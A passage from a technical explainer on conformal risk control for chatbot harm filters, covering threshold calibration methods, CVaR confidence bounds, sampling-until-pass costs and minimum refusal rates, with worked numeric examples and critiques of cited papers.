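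Their own repair starts from an *anchor*, a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe with a surplus of at least η per prompt. The final threshold may move past the anchor by at most h calibration answers. The next answer falls into this extra stretch with probability at most h/(n + 1), and reduces the surplus by at most 1 − α if it does. The extension therefore reduces the expected surplus by at most (1 − α)h/(n + 1), and the method chooses h so that the surplus covers this reduction, after a deduction for the chance that the anchor looks unsafe in the calibration set.

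The repaired method works but is cautious. On the CommonsenseQA dataset, with the model Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the anchor alone accepted 67% of answers and the extension raised this to 78%. Only 7.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, well under the target. The original rule accepted nearly all answers, and 16% of those were wrong. On TriviaQA the surplus was much smaller, although the scores ranked errors about equally well. The repaired method accepted between 0.4% and 39% of answers there, depending on the model. On the counterexample, it keeps only the safest 10% of answers. Versions of *Learn then Test* accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations. Their guarantee also holds with high probability for the threshold the operator uses.

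### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* uses *fixed-sequence testing* to handle risks that rise and fall. When the risk is measured among shown answers and the ratings are yes-or-no, the procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration ratings, the operator puts the thresholds in order, usually from the strictest to the loosest.
2. At each threshold, the operator takes the calibration answers that pass and counts the harmful ones. If the true harmful share were α, a binomial formula gives the probability of seeing so few.
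3. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the operator goes on to the next one. At the first failure the operator stops, and uses the last threshold that passed.

The grid argument for the mean also applies here, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains it for risks that are not monotone. The procedure differs from *LEC* in its stopping rule, because an operator who stops at the twelfth threshold cannot be misled by a lucky result at the four-hundredth.

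However, the scan may stop too early. The strictest thresholds let few answers through, and with α = δ = 0.05 no threshold can pass the test with fewer than 59 shown answers, even if all of them are harmless. An operator who starts with a threshold that lets through only 30 calibration answers will therefore stop at once and refuse everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 predictions in their image-classification experiment, and Kotte excluded those with fewer than 20.

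A scan also cannot continue past thresholds that fail the test. In the four-band counterexample, an operator scanning upward would probably stop at around 0.125 and never reach 0.60, where the system could accept 60% of answers and still meet the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for this by starting several scans at points chosen in advance and dividing δ among them. If δ = 0.05 is divided between two scans and one starts at 0.60, the operator would need roughly 900 calibration answers for an even chance of certifying that threshold, because its true error of 16.7% is close to the 20% target.

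The same framework lets an operator bound several risks together. A threshold must pass the test for every risk, and the operator doesn't have to divide δ among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to control three error rates of an object detector at once, including the share of real objects it missed. A chatbot company could bound both the risk over all prompts and the risk among shown answers. This seems to me the natural choice for a safety filter if the calibration set is large enough, because each bound makes up for a weakness of the other.

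Another approach is to choose which prompts to answer before calibrating anything else. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, explain that selection normally destroys exchangeability, because a cut-off computed from the calibration prompts alone treats the new prompt differently. They compute the cut-off from the calibration prompts and the new prompt together, so the accepted prompts remain exchangeable, and then apply the average rule to a second threshold within the accepted group. The guarantee is exact, but the system must redo the calculation for every new prompt. A version that needs less computation reuses the same thresholds and has a high-probability guarantee instead. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the risk among accepted answers together with the acceptance rate, which matters because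 a system can achieve a low risk by answering very few prompts.

### Deciding answer by answer

Bai and Jin avoid bounding the risk at a whole grid of thresholds. Their method, SCoRE, gives each new answer a number called a *risk-adjusted e-value* and shows the answer if the number is large enough. The harm L may be any value between 0 and 1. An e-value E is a non-negative number that satisfies

E[L · E] ≤ 1

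where the outer E is the expectation. An answer can therefore have a large e-value often only if its harm is usually small.

The construction relies on exchangeability and is valid regardless of the scorer's quality. Suppose we add up the harm of all the answers that score below some cut-off, including the new one. On average, the new answer contributes at most 1/(n + 1) of this total, because it is exchangeable with the n calibration answers. The condition therefore holds if an answer below the cut-off gets the e-value (n + 1) divided by the total harm, and any other answer gets 0. Since nobody has rated the new answer, SCoRE computes its e-value for every possible harm from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest.

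One of SCoRE's two guarantees bounds the *marginal deployment risk*, which is the mean harm over all prompts. To keep this risk at or below α, the system shows an answer when its e-value E is at least 1/α. For a shown answer, αE is at least 1, so the harm L is at most αLE, which averages at most α. With the recommended settings, this gives the same decisions as the average rule of *Conformal Risk Control*.

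The *selective deployment risk* is the expected average harm of the answers shown for a batch of m new prompts, where the average counts as zero if the system shows none. The system finds the largest k such that at least k answers have an e-value of m/(αk) or more, and shows those answers. Each shown answer then contributes at most α · L · E/m to the batch's average harm, where L is the answer's harm and E is its e-value. Summing over the m prompts gives an expected average harm of at most α.

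Bai and Jin tested both guarantees on a language model that writes radiology reports from chest X-rays. They measured harm by comparing 14 findings in each generated report with those in a reference report, and weighted false alarms and omissions differently. They used only 100 reports for calibration and 200 for testing, and the average harm stayed within the target under both guarantees over 100 runs. In simulations, methods that bound the risk at all thresholds at once also met their targets but accepted far fewer cases. The radiology result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it looks, because an automated labeller, CheXbert, extracted the findings from both reports.

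The selective guarantee suits a hospital that reviews 200 reports at a time better than it suits a chatbot. A chatbot usually has to answer each prompt as it arrives, and for a batch of one, the selective deployment risk equals the marginal risk. Even for larger batches, the selective guarantee is more lenient than a bound on the risk among shown answers, because empty batches count as zero. With a random scorer and 10% base harm, a system could meet a 5% target by showing every answer in half of its batches and none in the rest, even though 10% of the answers users saw would be harmful. Bai and Jin note that the selective risk and the risk among shown answers get closer as the batch grows, so an operator who relies on the selective guarantee needs large batches in which the system nearly always shows something.

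## Computing the threshold from human ratings

When an operator wants to bound the mean or CVaR over all prompts, Chen and colleagues compute the threshold with a procedure they call *conformal distortion risk control*.

### The procedure

1. The operator draws n prompts independently from the population the chatbot will serve.
2. The language model writes a fixed number of responses to each prompt, and a filter discards poor or repetitive ones. At most N candidates per prompt remain.
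3. The harm scorer scores every candidate, and people rate every candidate.
4. For each threshold λ on a grid, the operator records each prompt's harm r_λ(x). This is the worst human rating among the candidates that score below λ, or 0 if there are none.
5. From the n harms at each λ, the operator estimates the risk and adds a margin for sampling error. The sum is the upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ).
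6. The operator takes the largest λ for which the bound is at most α there and at every smaller threshold.

Chen and colleagues used LLaMA 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, then filtered them to at most 32 per prompt. The filter kept a response only if its perplexity was below 2.61 and its ROUGE-L overlap with the responses already kept was at most 0.26. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and ROUGE-L measures how long a sequence of words two texts share. The perplexity limit alone excluded about half of all responses.

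The threshold was set with 6,000 prompts, 60% of the total. Doing this with human raters could mean rating 192,000 responses, or 32 per prompt. An operator can avoid some of this work by having raters start with the lowest-scoring responses. The scan moves up from the lowest threshold and stops at the first one where the risk bound exceeds α, so responses that score above that point don't affect the result and don't need to be rated.

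### Why any surviving candidate will do

For each prompt, the operator records the highest harm rating among the passing candidates, so no candidate the chatbot shows can have a higher one. The mean, quantiles and CVaR of the harm users see therefore can't exceed those of the recorded harms. The operator can later change how the chatbot chooses among the passing candidates without collecting new ratings.

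This freedom makes the threshold stricter, because the operator has to set it as if the chatbot always showed the worst candidate that passes. Suppose 32 candidates pass for every prompt, and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful. A chatbot that picked one at random would show a harmful response 1% of the time, but one that always showed the worst would do so 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5% of the time.

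If an operator will always show the candidate with the lowest machine score, the recorded harm can instead be that candidate's human rating when its machine score is below λ, and 0 otherwise. This harm never falls as λ rises, so the same procedure works, and people have to rate only one response per prompt. The guarantee then covers only this way of choosing the response.

### The L-statistic margin

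To estimate CVaR over the worst tenth of 1,000 prompts, the operator sorts the 1,000 harms and averages the 100 largest. Other distortion risk measures put different weights on the sorted harms. Statisticians call any weighted sum of sorted values an *L-statistic*, and for large samples such sums are approximately normal under suitable conditions. Chen and colleagues use this to get their main bound:

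R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + z · σ̂(λ)/√n

Here z is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For CVaR over the worst 1 − β of prompts, the variance estimate is

σ̂²(λ) = Var( max{ r_λ(xᵢ), r_(⌈nβ⌉) } ) / (1 − β)²

where r_(⌈nβ⌉) is the harm at rank ⌈nβ⌉, counting from the mildest. With 1,000 prompts and β = 0.9, it is the 900th. The formula raises every milder harm to this value before taking the variance, so differences among the mild cases don't widen the margin. The division by (1 − β)² is there because the estimate averages only a tenth of the prompts.

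Suppose that at λ = 0.3 the calibration set has 10 prompts with a harm of 1.0, 70 with a harm of 0.2 and 920 with none. The worst 100 harms add up to 24, so the estimated CVaR is 0.24. The 900th harm is 0, so the maximum in the formula has no effect. The standard deviation of the harms is 0.111, so σ̂ is 0.111/0.1 = 1.11 and the margin is 1.645 × 1.11/√1,000, or about 0.058. Adding the margin to the estimate gives a bound of about 0.30.

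The 2025 paper has two errors in its formulas. The main text omits the division by √n, which the paper's algorithm includes. The general variance formula that the algorithm refers to omits the gaps between successive harms, so its result doesn't depend on the ratings. In the example above, it would give a margin of 0.009, less than a sixth of the correct one. This formula is right only if the harms are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The CVaR formula doesn't have this problem.

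### Two margins that hold at any sample size

The other two bounds, which Chen and colleagues take from Snell and colleagues, give upper limits for every quantile of the harm distribution at once. The operator averages these limits to bound CVaR.

The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality* concerns the share of prompts whose harm is at or below some level. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share in the calibration set is within ε of the true share at every level, where

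ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043. To bound the true 90% quantile, the operator therefore takes the calibration set's 94.3% quantile. For the top 4.3% of quantiles there is no higher calibration harm to take, so the operator has to assume the worst possible rating. (The 2025 paper uses the top of the machine scale here. That is correct only if the human scale doesn't go higher.)

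The *Berk–Jones* method uses a different margin at each rank. If the harms have a continuous distribution, the true share of prompts at or below the i-th smallest calibration harm follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. This distribution is much narrower for the lowest and highest ranks than for the middle ones. With 1,000 prompts, its standard deviation is about 0.016 at the 500th rank and 0.001 at the 1,000th. DKW allows for 4.3% of the population having a higher harm than the worst calibration prompt, although the chance that at least this share does is less than 10⁻¹⁹.

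To get limits that hold at all ranks together, the operator computes, for each rank, the probability that the true share would be as low as it actually is, or lower. The smallest of these n probabilities has a known distribution, and its δ-quantile sets the cut-off for every rank. Chen and colleagues print "max" here, but it has to be the minimum, as in Snell and colleagues' original method. Chen and colleagues repeated the Berk–Jones experiments only 3 times, compared with 15 for the others, because the cut-off takes a long time to compute. But the cut-off depends only on n and δ, so it can be computed once and used for every threshold.

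The table extends the earlier example to three thresholds. Suppose no candidate scores below 0.1, and the grid has no threshold between 0.1 and 0.2.

| λ | Prompts with harm 1.0 | Prompts with harm 0.2 | Estimated CVaR | L-statistic bound | Berk–Jones bound | DKW bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 70 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 104 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

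The Berk–Jones column uses a simple cut-off of δ/n at each rank, which makes the bounds somewhat too high. The exact cut-off would lower them but would not change the threshold chosen below.

With a target of 0.35, an operator who ignored sampling error would choose a threshold of 0.4. The L-statistic bound gives 0.3 and the Berk–Jones bound gives 0.2. With the DKW bound, the chatbot would have to refuse everything.

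DKW and Berk–Jones are looser partly because they bound every quantile, including those that don't affect CVaR over the worst tenth. Snell and colleagues therefore also developed a truncated Berk–Jones method, which ignores the low ranks and is tighter for CVaR. They divide δ among the thresholds so that their limits hold at all thresholds together. When the limits also bound every quantile, an operator can switch from CVaR to the mean or a quantile after seeing the data. Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't divide δ, but the operator has to fix the risk measure in advance.

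An operator who needs the guarantee to hold only on average can skip these margins and use the method of *Conformal Risk Training*, though the paper does not establish how tight its bound is.

### Refusals, rating scales and rare harms

Unlike the other two, the L-statistic guarantee is only asymptotic, and it assumes a continuous distribution of harms. Refusals violate this assumption because they all count as 0, and at a strict threshold most prompts may end in refusal. Human ratings often violate it too, because the rating scale is coarse. For example, if ten people each give a yes-or-no label, their average can take only eleven values.

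The normal approximation still works when many harms are exactly zero, with the same variance formula, as long as only one value of c minimizes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The minimizing c is the β-quantile, and for a fixed c the formula is an ordinary average. Averages of bounded harms are approximately normal in large samples even if the harms take only a few values.

Several values can be best if the ratings leave a gap exactly at β. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts have a harm of 1.0, 90 have a harm of 0.2, and 900 have none. The margin is 0.059. If one more prompt had a harm of 0.2, the 900th-lowest harm would change from 0 to 0.2 and the margin would drop to 0.041, although the estimate would stay at 0.28. An operator with coarse ratings can check for this by recomputing the margin with a slightly different β.

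Rare harm is a bigger problem. If none of the calibration prompts has any harm, the estimated variance and the margin are both zero. The bound is then 0, so the threshold passes any target.

Suppose ratings are yes-or-no, the calibration set has n = 1,000 prompts, and the target for CVaR over the worst tenth is 0.02, which allows harm in up to 0.2% of prompts. Suppose also that the true share of harmful prompts at the first unsafe threshold is 0.21%. If the calibration set contains one harmful prompt, the bound is about 0.026 and the operator correctly rejects the threshold. If it contains none, the operator accepts the threshold. This happens with probability 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 12%, more than twice the promised 5%. If the target were 0.10 and the true risk just above it, the operator would accept an unsafe threshold about 6.6% of the time.

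This problem affects the experiments of Chen and colleagues much less, because they used 6,000 calibration prompts and targets of 0.15 or more. With yes-or-no ratings, a CVaR of 0.15 over the worst tenth would mean about 90 harmful prompts in the calibration set, enough for a reasonable normal approximation. An operator with only a few harmful prompts would be safer with Berk–Jones.

The DKW and Berk–Jones bounds remain valid when refusals or a coarse rating scale give several prompts the same harm value. Chen and colleagues also assume a continuous distribution here, but only for simplicity, and Snell and colleagues prove the result for any distribution. With ties, the true share of prompts at or below the tied value can only be larger than in the continuous case, so the bounds are conservative.

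### How many prompts DKW needs

The DKW bound on CVaR can't fall below a certain value, however harmless the calibration responses are. The formula that Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive makes this easy to see. Let b be the worst possible rating and τ = 1 − β the tail fraction, so that τ = 0.1 for the worst tenth. If ε is less than τ, then with high probability

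CVaR over the worst τ ≤ (ε/τ) · b + (1 − ε/τ) · (calibration CVaR over the worst τ − ε)

The first term doesn't depend on the ratings. With n = 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so 43% of the worst tenth counts as maximally harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is at least 0.43, even if people rated every response 0. With n = 6,000, ε is 0.0175 and the bound is at least 0.175. With 184 prompts or fewer, ε exceeds 0.1 and the bound is always 1.

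For the first term to be no larger than the target α, the operator needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2τ²α²)

calibration prompts on a 0–1 scale. For the worst tenth and a target of 0.05, this is about 74,000 prompts, and the operator would need even more for any harmful answer to get through. For the worst half, about 3,000 would be enough. The number is so sensitive to τ because the operator has to divide the same ε by a smaller tail.

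One target Chen and colleagues set was 0.15 for the worst tenth, with 6,000 calibration prompts. By this formula, the DKW version can meet that target only by refusing every prompt. Snell and colleagues use a one-sided version of the inequality, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). This lowers the minimum from 0.18 to 0.16, which is still above the target.

If 0.3% of prompts had the worst possible harm, an operator who drew 1,000 prompts would still find all of them harmless about 5% of the time. A bound that is valid for all distributions must therefore be at least about 0.03 after 1,000 harmless prompts. The Berk–Jones bound is between 0.03 and 0.10 for that calibration set, and between 0.005 and 0.02 for 6,000 harmless prompts. The high minimum of 0.43 therefore comes from DKW, not from a lack of data.

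Snell and colleagues found the same pattern on an object-detection task. With 500 calibration images, they bounded the CVaR of a detection loss over the worst tenth. The average guarantee was 0.971 with a DKW-type margin, 0.453 with Berk–Jones and 0.419 with truncated Berk–Jones, while the actual CVaR under the DKW-type margin was about 0.23. They divided δ = 0.05 among 500 thresholds, which makes the one-sided ε about 0.096, so the first term alone (ε/0.1) contributes 0.96 of the 0.971. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, which doesn't divide δ, the DKW-type guarantee would have been at least 0.55.

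Pariente and Indelman also quote an older bound by Brown, which adds √(5 ln(3/δ)/(τn)) to the estimated CVaR on a 0–1 scale. For 1,000 prompts and the worst tenth, this margin is 0.45, about the same as the DKW minimum. Brown's bound is tighter for very small tails because τ appears under the square root. With 100,000 prompts and the worst hundredth, its margin is 0.14, while the DKW margin is at least 0.43. But Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution, so refusals are a problem for it too.

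Bounding a quantile takes far fewer prompts than bounding CVaR, because the operator can use a calibration harm ranked somewhat above that quantile as the bound. Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 calibration prompts to choose a system prompt for which the 92.5% quantile of toxicity was at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. With the same number of prompts, the DKW bound on CVaR over the worst tenth would be at least 0.23.

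The L-statistic margin can also make the threshold lower than it needs to be. In their 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues used the L-statistic method as a baseline, with 1,000 calibration samples and a target CVaR of 0.10 for the worst 15%. It chose such a low threshold that the actual CVaR stayed well below the target even when the sampling of responses didn't change over time. They call the result severely over-conservative. Sampling error probably explains part of this. With yes-or-no ratings, the method would accept nine harmful prompts out of 1,000 but not ten, so the highest estimated CVaR it could accept would be 0.06.

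### Showing answers the way the calibration counted them

Once the threshold λ̂ is set, the operator has to find a passing response for each new prompt. Chen and colleagues recommend sampling from the language model until a response scores below λ̂, because this takes the least computation. But sampling without a limit ends in a refusal only if no response can pass, whereas the calibration counted an empty candidate set as a harmless refusal.

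The following argument rests on these definitions, not on an experiment. If only 1% of responses to a prompt pass and the calibration used N = 32 candidates, the probability that no candidate passes is 0.99³², or about 72%, and the operator then records a harm of 0. After deployment, the chatbot keeps sampling until a response passes, which takes 100 attempts on average, and shows that response. The theorem covers only responses chosen from the candidate set, so it doesn't cover one found on the hundredth attempt.

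This can break the guarantee if the scorer's mistakes are concentrated on such prompts. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are provocations. The scorer correctly gives high scores to 99% of the responses to them, but the other 1% are coded insults that score below λ̂ and that people rate 1.0. Responses to all other prompts are harmless. On average, the operator records harm for 27.5% of the provocations, so the mean risk appears to be 0.0275 and the CVaR over the worst tenth about 0.275. With unlimited sampling, every provocation would get an insult, so the mean risk would be 0.10 and the CVaR 1.0. More calibration prompts wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates of 0.0275 and 0.275 more precise.

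The calibration can also overstate harm. If all responses to a prompt pass and 1% of them are harmful, the worst of 32 is harmful 27.5% of the time, but the chatbot shows a harmful one only 1% of the time. If few of the passing responses are harmful, the calibration understates a prompt's harm when fewer than about one in N of its responses pass, which for N = 32 is a pass rate below about 3%. The two errors may cancel across prompts, so a low measured risk after deployment doesn't prove that the guarantee covers unlimited sampling.

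The remedy is to cap sampling at the number of responses used in calibration and apply the same filter. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the chatbot would generate at most 40 responses, apply the same perplexity and similarity limits, keep at most 32 candidates, and refuse if none scores below λ̂. The harm of a new prompt then has the same distribution as the harms in the calibration set. Without the perplexity limit, the distributions would also differ, because the chatbot could show kinds of responses that the raters never saw.

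The chatbot can generate candidates one at a time and stop at the first that passes. This works because the filter compares each response only with those already kept, so later responses can't remove an earlier one from the candidate set. If 1% of responses pass and the filter keeps all 32, stopping early takes 27.5 attempts on average, compared with 100 for unlimited sampling.

The 2026 follow-up by Chen and colleagues uses a fixed number of candidates, and the chatbot shows nothing if the threshold excludes them all. They describe this as the protocol of their 2025 paper. The calibration step is the same, but the 2025 paper advises continuing to sample.

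*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports a related problem in an experiment on factual accuracy. Its method also samples responses until one passes a scorer's threshold, but the experiment limited the number of attempts. When a prompt reached the limit, the system either abstained or, as a worst case, returned a single false claim with the highest possible score. With the worst-case response and only 20 calibration samples, the guarantee failed for demanding targets in some settings, as more prompts reached the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on what the system does after the last attempt, and the operator has to count that outcome the same way during calibration.

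Some operators may find the refusals unacceptable. They could raise N, but they would then have more responses to rate, and the worst of a larger set tends to be worse. *SAFER* (2025) uses calibration data to choose the number of samples. It measures how often a given number of sampled answers includes no acceptable one, puts an upper confidence bound on that rate, and picks the smallest number whose bound meets the target. If even the largest permitted number is too small, the system abstains. An operator borrowing this idea would have to choose N on separate prompts before calibrating λ, because N affects the recorded harms.

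An operator who wants no refusals would have to calibrate on human ratings of responses from unlimited sampling. Because the chatbot would always show a response, a stricter threshold would no longer guarantee less harm, and there might be no threshold that meets the target.

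## What a misaligned scorer costs

The guarantee holds when the scorer disagrees with human raters. Because of the disagreement, though, users get refusals, the filter withholds harmless answers, and the language model has to generate extra responses.

Scoring errors can cause a refusal, extra expense, or both. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the scorer gives 0.6 to a harmless answer about contraception. If the chatbot writes only one response per prompt, the user gets a refusal. If it writes up to 32, a later one may pass. The user then notices nothing, but the operator has paid for the extra responses. If all 32 score too high, the operator pays for all of them and the user still gets a refusal.

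The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of the scorer, because a refusal is right when every response generated for a prompt is harmful. The share of harmless responses that the filter withholds is more informative. An operator can measure it on the calibration set, where people have already rated the responses, unless the operator saved money by leaving the high-scoring ones unrated.

### Sampling until a response passes

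Suppose the chatbot never refuses and keeps sampling until a response scores below the threshold λ̂. If each response to a prompt passes with probability p, the chatbot needs 1/p attempts on average. Chen and colleagues count each response as one unit of cost and average over prompts:

Cost(λ̂) = E_x[ 1 / P(r_m(y) < λ̂ | x) ]

Suppose that for 90% of prompts, half of the responses pass, and for the other 10%, only one in a hundred does. The mean is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 responses per prompt. The hard 10% of prompts account for 10 of those 11.8, or 85% of the computation.

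The overall pass rate doesn't show how many attempts the hard prompts need. In the example, 45% of all responses pass, which would suggest a mean of about 2.2 attempts per prompt. If the pass rate on the hard prompts fell to one in a thousand, the overall rate would still be 45%, but the mean would rise to 101.8 attempts. If some prompts have no response that can pass, the mean is infinite. Chen and colleagues note that the number of attempts could grow to infinity as the target approaches zero, unless the chatbot is allowed to refuse.

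The hard prompts also make it difficult to estimate the average number of attempts needed to get a passing response. Chen and colleagues estimate each prompt's pass rate by sampling. With 40 responses, a prompt with a true pass rate of 1% has no passing response about two times in three, which makes the estimated number of attempts one divided by zero. If exactly one response passes, the estimate is 40 attempts, when the true mean is 100. An operator who leaves out the prompts with no passing response will therefore underestimate the average, possibly by a lot.

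Capping the number of attempts avoids some of the extra attempts but causes more refusals. The table shows this trade-off for the same example, with the threshold held fixed.

| Maximum responses per prompt | Average responses generated | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 9.1% |
| 32 | 4.6 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 3.7% |
| No cap | 11.8 | 0% |

The first ten attempts remove most of the refusals cheaply. After that, nearly all the extra computation goes to the hard tenth. (An operator who raised the cap would also have to recalibrate, and would usually get a stricter threshold.)

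Whether a better scorer would help depends on why those prompts are hard. They may be provocations that the model mostly answers with abuse, so that nearly every reply should be blocked. They may also be ordinary questions about subjects that the scorer wrongly rates as harmful. For example, a chatbot that relied on Perspective's early scores would probably have refused or resampled more often when users wrote about being gay, and an average over all users wouldn't show that difference.

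*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calls this kind of sampling "often computationally infeasible". Its system checks each claim while the model is writing the answer. When a guardrail model flags a claim, the system has the model rewrite only that claim. If an answer has ten claims and each passes independently with probability 0.8, only 11% of complete answers pass, so the model would write about 93 claims on average for each answer shown. Rewriting one claim at a time reduces that average to 12.5.

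The paper also states a theorem that, without its extra safety resampling, the method produces each acceptable answer as often as resampling whole answers would. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose the model begins half of its answers with an opening that leads to an acceptable ending 90% of the time, and the other half with one that does so 10% of the time. Both openings pass the check. The riskier opening appears in a tenth of the answers shown if the system resamples whole answers, but in half of them if it rewrites only the ending. An operator who adopts the method should therefore have people rate answers that the method itself produced. Kang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't involve such ratings, because they define risk as one minus the guardrail's own score for "safe".

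### The refusals that no scorer can avoid

A chatbot may have to refuse some prompts to limit the risk among the answers it shows, however good its scorer is. Kotte derives the minimum refusal rate for a system that has one response to each prompt and either shows it or refuses.

Let μ be the base harm, meaning the mean rating if the system showed every response, and let p be the share of prompts it answers. The shown answers have an average harm of at most α, so they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, because no rating exceeds 1. Therefore

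μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

refusal rate = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

With μ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the operator has to withhold at least 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of answers, even with a perfect scorer. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the operator has to withhold 53 of the harmful ones, which leaves 47 harmful answers among 947.

With a perfect scorer, an operator who bounds risk over all prompts has a slightly lower minimum refusal rate of μ − α, or 5.0%, because refused prompts still count in the average. The choice between the two targets therefore hardly matters with a perfect scorer, though it does with a random one.

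If the worst rating that occurs is M < 1, each refusal removes less harm, so the minimum refusal rate rises to (μ − α)/(M − α). In the example, M = 0.5 gives a minimum of 11.1%.

Kotte applied the formula to language models that extract names from text, answer factual questions and classify inputs, measuring errors instead of harm. For a target error of 0.10, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error of 0.24 on one name-extraction dataset has to refuse at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base error of 0.42 has to refuse at least 35.6%. The minimum is 78% on the question-answering dataset NQ Open, where the average error was 0.80. These minimums depend on the language model's base error, so improving the model lowers them but improving the scorer doesn't.

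Kotte also checked the formula in 159 combinations of model, dataset and target where the base error μ was above the target α. Neither the calibrated systems nor an oracle that knew every true error refused less than the formula's minimum. A simpler formula, 1 − α/μ, was not a true minimum in 156 of the 159 combinations, because the oracle could refuse less. For μ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the simpler formula gives 50%, which is how much an operator with a random scorer has to refuse to bound risk over all prompts.

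Most systems refuse more than the minimum, and Kotte divides the excess into two parts. The *dispersion gap* is the extra refusal even the oracle needs because harm is spread over many moderately bad answers. The *ordering gap* is the further refusal the real scorer needs because it ranks answers less accurately than the oracle does.

In one of Kotte's examples, the ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so μ = 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The formula gives a minimum refusal rate of one third. But the oracle has to withhold the worse half of the answers to bring the average of the rest down to 0.25, so the dispersion gap is one sixth. If the score is unrelated to harm, the system has to refuse everything, and the ordering gap is the remaining half.

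A better scorer can shrink only the ordering gap, because the dispersion gap depends on the ratings alone. The dispersion gap is zero when enough answers have the worst possible rating. It is always zero with yes-or-no ratings, so the whole excess then comes from the scorer. The next table again uses μ = 0.10 and α = 0.05 and adds an intermediate scorer that places 80% of the harmful answers in its highest-scoring fifth but can't distinguish answers within that fifth or within the rest.

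| Scorer | Minimum refusals | Ordering gap | Total refused | Harmless answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.3% | 0 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Intermediate | 5.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| Random | 5.3% | 94.7% | 100% | 90% |

All figures are shares of all prompts. The intermediate scorer makes many mistakes, but it avoids about nine tenths of the refusals that the random scorer requires.

These figures assume that the operator knows the true risk at each threshold. In practice, the operator has to add a margin for sampling error, which causes more refusals. Kotte compared three margins on the 51 set-ups that met their target under all three. The average refusal rate was 7.6% with Hoeffding's bound, 6.9% with a bound that uses the variance of the losses, and 6.2% with a bound based on a betting argument. Changing the margin is free, so it is worth trying before paying for a new scorer.

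Small improvements to the scorer may not reduce refusals noticeably. Kotte combined several confidence scores into one and measured how often the result ranked a bad output as riskier than a good one. This frequency rose in 23 of 34 set-ups, but by only 0.004 on average, and the combined score met no target that a single score had missed. In the two cases where it met a target under the betting bound, it lowered refusals by about 1.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the theory, because such a small gain in ranking leaves the ordering gap almost unchanged.

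The minimum doesn't apply in the same way to a chatbot that can resample. If 10% of the responses to every prompt are harmful and the scorer is perfect, the chatbot can discard each harmful response and try again, so it never has to refuse and generates an average of 1.11 responses per prompt. With a random scorer, resampling doesn't help, because 10% of the responses that pass are harmful however many the chatbot generates.

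### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues measured how the amount of sampling needed changes with the scorer. They drew 10,000 prompts for Llama 2 7B at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether models continue them with toxic text. They set the threshold using 60% of the prompts, with up to 32 responses each, and tested it on the other 40%.

Chen and colleagues used scores from Detoxify in place of human ratings, and their harm scorers were versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The retraining data were the most and least toxic comments from a public set of online comments, making up 15%, 30% or 70% of the whole. The three resulting scorers had Spearman correlations with the original Detoxify of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 across all candidate responses. Training on the extremes also changed the scale of the scores. The retrained scorers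 gave mostly low scores, while the original's scores had a heavier tail, so a cut-off taken from the original would probably have been too lenient when applied to the retrained scorers.

They bounded CVaR over the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and a failure probability of 5%. They also bounded the corresponding quantiles. To find realistic targets, they removed the most toxic cases and computed the CVaR of the rest. It was about 0.36 without the worst tenth and 0.14 without the worst fifth, so even an oracle would have had to discard roughly 10% to 20% of cases to meet these targets.

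On the test prompts, the realised CVaR stayed at or below the target with all three scorers and all three margins. It came closest to the target with the L-statistic margin, and the distance was nearly the same for the worst half as for the worst tenth. The DKW and Berk–Jones margins became more conservative as the tail got smaller. For quantiles, the L-statistic version matched the target almost exactly.

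For every tail size, the amount of sampling needed fell as the correlation rose. It also fell as the target was relaxed, and the L-statistic margin required the least sampling in every setting. Chen and colleagues show these results only as curves, without numerical values, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than any particular reduction in sampling.

The evidence on risk is weaker than it may look, because the curves show averages over at most 15 random splits of the same prompts. An average can stay below the target even if more than 5% of the splits exceed it.

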